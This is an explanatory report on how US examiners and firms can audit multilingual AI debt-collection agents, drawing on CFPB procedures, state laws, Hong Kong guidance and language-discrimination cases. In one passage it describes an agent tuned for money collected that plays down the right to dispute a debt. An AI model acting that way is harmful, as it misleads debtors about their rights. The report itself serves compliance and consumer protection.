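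New York City requires more records from licensed agencies, including a monthly log of the date, time and length of each call. Industry representatives called the city's record-keeping rules impracticable and burdensome. NYC DCWP replied that many of the rules had applied since 2010 and were central to its oversight. An auditor can use the agencies' records of language preference to draw a separate sample of Vietnamese speakers, including those whose calls were in English.

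## How supervisors examine and how firms audit themselves

Examiners can demand recordings, instructions and account records that an outside tester might never see. The CFPB has published detailed procedures for examining debt collectors and for finding unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Both date from March 2022 and neither mentions chatbots or AI agents, so examiners have to adapt steps designed for human collectors. The agency now carries out few examinations, so most companies will have to find their agents' mistakes themselves.

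### An examination, step by step

The UDAAP chapter of the CFPB manual covers the general bans, and the CFPB's *Examination Procedures Debt Collection* (2022) covers the FDCPA and related laws. The agency still offered the debt collection procedures on its web page *Debt collection examination procedures* (2022) in June 2026. The CFPB supervises outside collectors that take in more than $10 million a year from collecting consumer debts.

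Suppose examiners review a debt collector whose voice agent calls people in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. They begin by assessing the risks and writing a memo that sets the scope. The debt collection procedures have seven modules, on subjects such as communications, disputes, payments and lawsuits, and an examination may cover only one. The choice of modules can determine whether anyone checks language, because the steps on whether the collector identifies itself and discloses its purpose are in Module 2, while the step on the language of the disclosure is in Module 4. Examiners who use only Module 2 could confirm that the agent gave a disclosure without checking whether Vietnamese speakers heard it in English.

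Next, the examiners request documents, which can include policies, board minutes, training materials, scripts, recorded calls, complaint files, vendor contracts and internal audit reports. The UDAAP list also includes documentation on software testing and the use of models and algorithms, which should be broad enough to include the agent's instructions and its test results in each language. The CFPB's *Compliance Management Review* (2017) describes a related review of how the company's board, compliance staff and service providers prevent violations.

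The examiners then listen to a sample of calls. For the disputes module, they should listen to live calls as well as recordings. They can choose the sample at random or by judgement, but neither document tells them to sample each language separately. A sample drawn from all calls may therefore include few or no Vietnamese calls.

Complaints help examiners decide where to look. Many similar complaints about one product are a warning sign, and even a single substantive complaint can justify a closer look. Examiners also consider complaints against the company's vendors and look for high numbers of refunds, which may not appear in complaint files. The CFPB warns that an absence of complaints doesn't prove that a company is complying. It is especially weak evidence when customers would have to complain in English.

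Examiners interview managers and staff to find out whether they understand the rules and follow them. Questioning the agent is less useful, because a language model can describe its instructions correctly and still fail to follow them. Examiners can learn more from the people who write those instructions, and could ask them, for example, who at the company can read what the agent tells customers in Vietnamese. Examiners who want to interview customers have to consult headquarters first.

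Examiners also consult headquarters before citing a UDAAP violation. Less serious findings usually lead to a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that the company fix a problem. The CFPB can instead open an enforcement case, which may end in refunds, a penalty and years of reporting.

### What examiners ask about language and software

The two documents make three explicit points about language. Under the UDAAP chapter, examiners consider whether call centres respond effectively to consumers, including those with limited English proficiency. The debt collection procedures restate Regulation F's rule on the language of required disclosures and have examiners check that translated notices are complete and accurate.

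The point about call centres is the broadest because it doesn't depend on which languages the company has chosen to offer. But the CFPB doesn't define an effective response, and an examination manual cannot create a duty to serve customers in Vietnamese. An examiner who found that Vietnamese callers seldom got an answer would still need to tie this to a legal violation.

Several other steps apply well to agents even though the CFPB designed them for older technology. Examiners check whether a company tests its computer programs so that customers receive accurate and timely disclosures. When a collector uses "newer technology" to contact people, examiners look at how it identifies itself. They also assess how easily callers can reach a live person, how long they wait and how many hang up. These figures would be more useful if they were broken down by language.

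Other steps assume that a person is talking to the customer. An examiner could adapt them as follows:

| What examiners review for human staff | A possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Scripts | Every version of the agent's instructions and approved sentences, with the dates of use |
| Training and qualifications | Test results for each language before release |
| Pay and bonuses | The results the company uses to choose or tune the agent, such as money collected per call |
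| Discipline for breaking rules | How quickly the company can switch off a language or restore an older version |
| Monitoring of individual employees | Failures by language, model version and type of request |

As the row on pay shows, the CFPB has examiners check whether bonuses encourage staff to mistreat customers. A company creates a similar pressure when it keeps whichever version of an agent collects the most money, and it may end up with one that plays down the right to dispute a debt.

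Parts of the UDAAP chapter are no longer a reliable guide to the law. In March 2022, the CFPB added passages that treated discrimination as a possible unfair practice even where fair lending laws don't apply. The *Complaint* (2022) in a Texas federal lawsuit argued that this exceeded the agency's powers, and the court set aside the change in September 2023. The points about language don't depend on those passages.

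### Supervision in 2026

The CFPB expected to carry out fewer than 70 examinations in 2026, all remotely, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB to Slash Examinations, Switch to All-Virtual Reviews* (2026). It averaged more than 600 "supervisory events" a year from fiscal 2020 to 2024. The reduction is clearly large, but the exact rate of decline can't be calculated from these figures because they use different units.

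Examiners can listen to an AI agent's recordings and read its logs from anywhere, so working remotely is probably a minor handicap. The small number of examinations matters much more. According to the CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025), the agency had already closed nearly 1,500 supervisory actions, 76% of the total.

The remaining examinations are also narrower. In November 2025, the agency announced a "humility pledge" for examiners to read to companies at the start of each examination. Orrick's *CFPB adopts ‘Humility Pledge’ for examinations* (2025) summarises the main commitments:

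- Companies get advance notice, and examinations take less time.
- Examiners request only information that fits the agency's priorities and the agreed scope.
- Findings focus on patterns of violations that cause "substantive and identifiable" harm.
- The agency encourages companies to report their own violations and prefers to resolve problems without enforcement.

When officials announced the 2026 plans at the January meeting, they told examiners that the pledge's principles would guide their work but didn't say whether examiners had to recite it.

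Under these principles, some language failures are more likely than others to lead to a finding. An agent that overstates every Vietnamese speaker's balance causes a loss that examiners can calculate. Omitting half the required disclosure violates Regulation F just as clearly, but few customers could show a loss from it.

The rules may change too. The CFPB's July 2026 agenda, summarised by Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), scheduled early work for November 2026 on clarifying the UDAAP standards. The agency also planned to propose new tests for deciding which debt collectors it supervises. Raising the $10 million threshold would remove some collectors from its examinations, though they would still have to obey the FDCPA.

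A change of leadership has made little visible difference. In July 2026, acting director Russell Vought was unapologetic before Congress about trying to cut supervision (Williams, 2026, *Democrats preview tough oversight of CFPB post midterms*). Mark Paoletta, the agency's chief legal officer, replaced him in August (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). Paoletta had written the April 2025 email telling staff to halve the number of supervisory events.

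The agency's work has also become harder for outsiders to follow. In June 2026 it removed supervisory reports and more than a decade of consumer guidance from its website, according to *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (Berry, 2026). The GAO found in December that the agency had not answered its questions about supervisory trends. The agency also did not explain how it maintains and analyses data in its recently changed complaint system, according to *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (Bracken, 2026). Its general counsel called the matter a "non-existent issue". But if the system mishandles complaints from people with limited English, examiners will miss some of the best evidence of how an agent performs in Spanish or Vietnamese.

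Other regulators still examine banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Federal Debt Collection Practices Act Examination Procedures* applies to every institution the Fed supervises, including small community banks. The procedures came from a joint body of federal regulators, so other bank supervisors have them too.

### What states and the FTC do about agents

The CFPB says it will give low priority to companies that states have "ample authority" to supervise. The GAO reports that the CFPB has not defined that phrase or identified the companies. The CFPB has also withdrawn from joint enforcement with states. As a result, a debt collector licensed in several states may face several separate reviews, and a lender in a state with weak supervision may face none.

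Some states have written rules for AI agents. Under Utah's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, a company accused of violating consumer protection law cannot argue in its defence that generative AI made the unlawful statement. California's law on reaching a human takes effect in January 2027. Neither law has a separate test for languages, but both apply to what an agent does in Spanish.

Older state laws on language can also cover agents. According to *Cracking the Code*, a National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) report (Cabañez, 2024), mortgage lenders and brokers in Massachusetts must take reasonable steps to communicate the material facts in a language the borrower understands. The District of Columbia forbids knowingly taking advantage of a customer's inability to understand the language of an agreement. Knowledge is often hard to prove, but an agent's log might show that the customer said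 *no entiendo* ("I don't understand") three times before agreeing to pay.

The FTC has so far acted mainly against exaggerated claims about AI agents. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold conversational agents as a replacement for human sales and service staff, alleging that the company misled small businesses about their likely earnings and about refunds. It had earlier accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

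These cases concern what the sellers promised, not what an agent told a debtor. They still matter to collectors because a vendor may advertise an agent as compliant in 40 languages after testing it in three. The FTC could use the theory behind the DoNotPay case against that vendor, but the collector that relied on the claim would remain responsible for its own calls.

### Hong Kong's guidance for banks

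The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks, addresses generative AI more directly than the CFPB's manual does. An August 2024 circular on consumer protection made each bank's board and senior management accountable for what its AI systems do. Banks must tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI and explain its limits. Where possible, customers should be able to opt out and ask for a person. The authority expects people to keep control of decisions in the early stages of use so that the output is accurate and not misleading.

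The authority also runs a sandbox, a controlled programme in which banks test generative AI and receive feedback from their supervisor. The supervisor can therefore learn about problems before customers do, whereas a CFPB examiner normally sees an agent only after customers have used it.

Hong Kong's principles clearly apply to software, but they include no method for a bank to test whether a Cantonese answer is misleading. The CFPB's procedures turn legal duties into detailed questions, but they are written for human collectors. An American company could use the CFPB's questions as its checks and Hong Kong's principles to decide who is responsible for the results.

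### Enforcement cases about language

In the clearest federal case, GE Capital Retail Bank, now Synchrony Bank, withheld two debt relief offers from customers whose accounts carried a "Spanish-preferred" marker or a Puerto Rico address, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2014). The case involved no AI or faulty translation. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

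Between January 2009 and March 2012, the bank mailed the offers to other customers who had fallen behind. One gave a credit of $25 to $100 to those who brought their accounts up to date. The other let customers settle a debt by paying 25% to 55% of the balance. Otherwise eligible customers with the Spanish marker or a Puerto Rico address received neither offer, even in English.

To connect the exclusion with national origin, the CFPB cited survey data showing that 34% of Hispanic people aged five and over spoke Spanish at home and English less than very well, compared with 0.22% of non-Hispanic white people. It also found that no legitimate business need justified the exclusion.

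About 108,000 customers were due at least $169 million in relief. The Department of Justice, which brought a parallel case, called this the federal government's largest credit card discrimination settlement in its announcement, *Justice Department and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Reach $169 Million Settlement*. Only $8 million of the relief was paid directly to customers. Another $158 million came from reducing or cancelling debts that the bank had already written off as uncollectible, which still benefited people facing collection.

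Synchrony (2014) said in its press release that its internal audit had identified the omission and that it promptly told the CFPB. An auditor who does not understand Spanish could find the same fault in a conversational agent by comparing how often eligible customers in each language receive an offer.

The same order covered a separate problem with sales calls. Until May 2012, service staff who sold the bank's optional card products had no full script, only a statement to read at the end of the call. Some of them misrepresented the products' costs and benefits. The CFPB found that the bank's monitoring was ineffective and that the practices potentially affected about 638,000 customers. A company could repeat this mistake in any language if it lets a conversational agent improvise a sales pitch and then adds an approved disclosure.

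The CFPB ended the consent order on May 12, 2025. Its *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) states that the bank had met its obligations, including at least $259 million in redress and a $3.5 million penalty. It also states that the original order had relied partly on disparate impact, which the president had ordered agencies to stop using as far as possible.

A similar case would be harder to bring under the current Regulation B, which requires proof of intent, but perhaps not impossible, since the bank used a language marker to exclude people. It would be harder still if an agent merely left out an offer when replying in Spanish.

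In 2017, the CFPB ordered two American Express banks to compensate customers in Puerto Rico and other US territories for inferior card terms, and found discrimination against some customers who preferred Spanish. In a 2023 lawsuit, the CFPB and the Department of Justice alleged that Colony Ridge, a Texas land developer, advertised land in Spanish but gave buyers important documents only in English. According to Cabañez, CFPB examiners had reported a similar problem on a smaller scale in 2016, when they found that some bilingual staff failed to tell customers about benefits they could have received.

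### A firm's own audit

A company can organise its audit around the questions examiners would ask, and it can also check the agent before customers use it. No federal rule prescribes a programme for auditing AI agents, so the steps below combine the CFPB's general expectations with faults found in tests of agents.

#### List the languages

The company first needs to know which languages its agent will actually speak. A tester can send the same simple request, such as "I have a question about my debt", in every language common among the company's customers, plus some that are not. For a voice agent, native speakers or recordings can do the same. The results fall into four groups:

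| | The agent replies in the language | The agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The company approved the language** | Test it fully before release | Repair it, and stop advertising it meanwhile |
| **The company did not approve the language** | Block it, or approve and test it | Check that the customer gets a clear refusal and another way to get help |

The tester should ask for Tagalog again halfway through an English conversation, because an agent that refuses it in the first reply may accept it later. Someone should also check the company's website and letters. If the company promises service in Vietnamese there, blocking Vietnamese in the agent could make that promise misleading.

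#### Test before release and after changes

Before testing, the company should decide which results would stop a launch, and it should apply those criteria to each language separately. If the Spanish agent passes but the Vietnamese one often misses disputes, the company can release the Spanish version and send Vietnamese speakers to an interpreter. Nobody whose bonus depends on the launch date should approve the launch.

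After release, a company needs to retest the agent in every language each time the agent changes. Vendors make some changes without warning, but the company can detect many of these by running a small fixed set of test calls each night, such as ten per language, and looking for sudden differences. Ten calls are far too few to estimate a violation rate, but they can show that the agent has stopped giving the Spanish disclosure altogether.

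#### Monitor real calls

Companies should separate live monitoring results by language. Suppose a company receives 30 complaints from 10,000 English calls and one from 1,000 Vietnamese calls. The Vietnamese rate may be a third of the English rate only because the complaint form is in English. Native speakers should therefore review a random sample of Vietnamese calls even when nobody has complained.

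Based on the Synchrony case, a company can also compare how often its agent offers hardship plans to eligible customers in each language. If the agent offers a plan to 400 of 2,000 eligible English speakers (20%) and 12 of 150 eligible Vietnamese speakers (8%), then 30 of the Vietnamese speakers would have received an offer at the English rate. The company can then listen to the Vietnamese speakers' calls to see whether the agent failed to mention the plan or failed to recognise that the customer was in difficulty.

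#### Put testing into vendor contracts

Many companies buy their agents from outside suppliers. The CFPB procedures have examiners check whether a collector reviews its service providers' policies and training, sets clear expectations in contracts, monitors compliance and acts promptly on problems. For an AI agent, the contract could require the vendor to:

- give notice before changing the model or speech software, and keep the old version available during testing;
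- let the company or its auditor run test calls in every language;
- hand over recordings, transcripts, tool requests and version numbers;
- switch off a language within hours if it starts to fail;
- help find affected customers and share the cost of compensating them.

A vendor may resist some of these terms, particularly if the customer is small. But without access to records, a collector may not be able to show an examiner what its agent said.

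#### Correct the harm

Repairing the agent is only part of the response to a violation. Suppose an update makes the agent tell Vietnamese speakers that disputing a debt by phone stops collection, when only a written dispute does. The company discovers the error six weeks later.

The company should first switch off the agent in Vietnamese, then use the version number and call logs to find everyone who heard the false statement, not just those in the audit sample. It can pause collection for anyone who disputed a debt by phone and write to the others in Vietnamese with the correct instructions. Some will have missed the thirty-day deadline, so the company could treat their late disputes as timely. It should also correct any credit reports that failed to mention a dispute and refund payments that customers made because of the error. The Synchrony order is a useful measure for refunds because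 it covered lost interest and indirect damages as well as the value of the missing offers.

The last step is to add the failed conversation to the test set and decide whether to report the violation. The CFPB currently prefers to resolve self-reported problems without enforcement, which makes reporting more attractive, but this preference doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs.

#### When the results are confidential

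Companies may worry that an audit will create evidence against them. ECOA partly addresses this with a privilege for voluntary "self-tests". If a creditor tests its own compliance with the Act and takes appropriate corrective action on likely violations, government agencies and applicants generally cannot obtain the results or use them in ECOA matters.

The privilege covers only tests that create new information, so staged calls by testers may qualify but a review of existing recordings does not. It also applies only to claims and examinations under ECOA, so a test showing that the agent gave a false balance in Spanish could still become evidence in an FDCPA case. A company that wants the protection should get legal advice before it designs the test.

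### The dispute over mandatory language access

Companies have long argued that offering more languages exposes them to more liability. In 2020, the CFPB asked lenders what stopped them from serving people with limited English. As Cabañez recounts, the lenders feared legal trouble if they offered some languages but not others, recorded customers' language preferences, or helped customers in another language only at certain stages of a loan.

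The fear has some basis. Several state laws require translated contracts only when a business negotiates or advertises in another language, so a business can avoid the duty by using only English. Some courts have suggested in passing that an English-only policy is the easiest way to comply with civil rights law.

Cabañez explains that the CFPB (2021) tried to reassure companies by saying that failing to offer help in all of the more than 350 languages spoken in the United States does not by itself violate fair lending law. Companies could add languages in phases, based on documented customer needs, and tell customers the limits of the service. The agency advised them to prioritize essential information about credit terms, defaults and debt collection.

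The Synchrony case also supports the industry's argument less than it might seem to. The bank was punished for withholding money-saving offers from customers who preferred Spanish, not for offering a few services in imperfect Spanish. Sending those customers the English letter would have avoided the exclusion.

Consumer advocates respond that encouragement has failed. Cabañez's main example is the mortgage market, where regulators published translated forms and glossaries and tried to get lenders to ask borrowers which language they preferred. Industry representatives objected that the question would create expectations lenders couldn't meet, although the draft form said service in that language might not be available. The question was optional for several years, and lenders apparently seldom used it. In March 2023, the agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made it mandatory for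 loans the two companies can buy.

Advocates also point to a CFPB study of 16 large mortgage servicers, in which the number of delinquent borrowers who left a payment pause without further help fell among English speakers but not among those with limited English. This is consistent with the claim that language barriers deprive people of a chance at relief, but doesn't prove it, because the two groups may also have differed in income, type of loan or willingness to contact the servicer.

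Cabañez's strongest argument may be that a lender earns money by speaking Spanish to a new customer but has less reason to pay for Spanish when that customer falls behind on payments. Cabañez therefore wants uniform duties that apply whether or not a company chooses to use another language. These include bilingual English and Spanish documents, short notices in other languages about available help, and widely available interpreters. In July 2024, the CFPB proposed some language duties for mortgage servicers. Its July 2026 agenda still listed a final rule on mortgage servicing, but with streamlining as the stated aim.

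Conversational agents weaken the argument that serving customers in other languages costs too much. A company that already pays for an agent in English can often add Vietnamese for much less than the cost of bilingual staff. Agents also make state translation laws easier to enforce. Cabañez notes that customers struggle to prove years later which language a salesperson used, whereas an agent's log can show this in minutes.

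But cheap service in many languages could make a simple mandate less valuable. If the law required only that a collector "offer Vietnamese", the collector could comply with an agent that regularly mishears surnames and misses disputes. Customers might lose access to a human interpreter who would have served them better. A useful mandate would have to cover service quality and require a way to reach a person.

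Lawmakers could offer some protection from liability to companies that test their agents in each language, keep the results and compensate customers for mistakes. This would answer part of the industry's objection and give companies a reason to look for failures. Advocates could reasonably object that customers would bear the cost of errors the tests missed, so the protection might cover penalties but not refunds.
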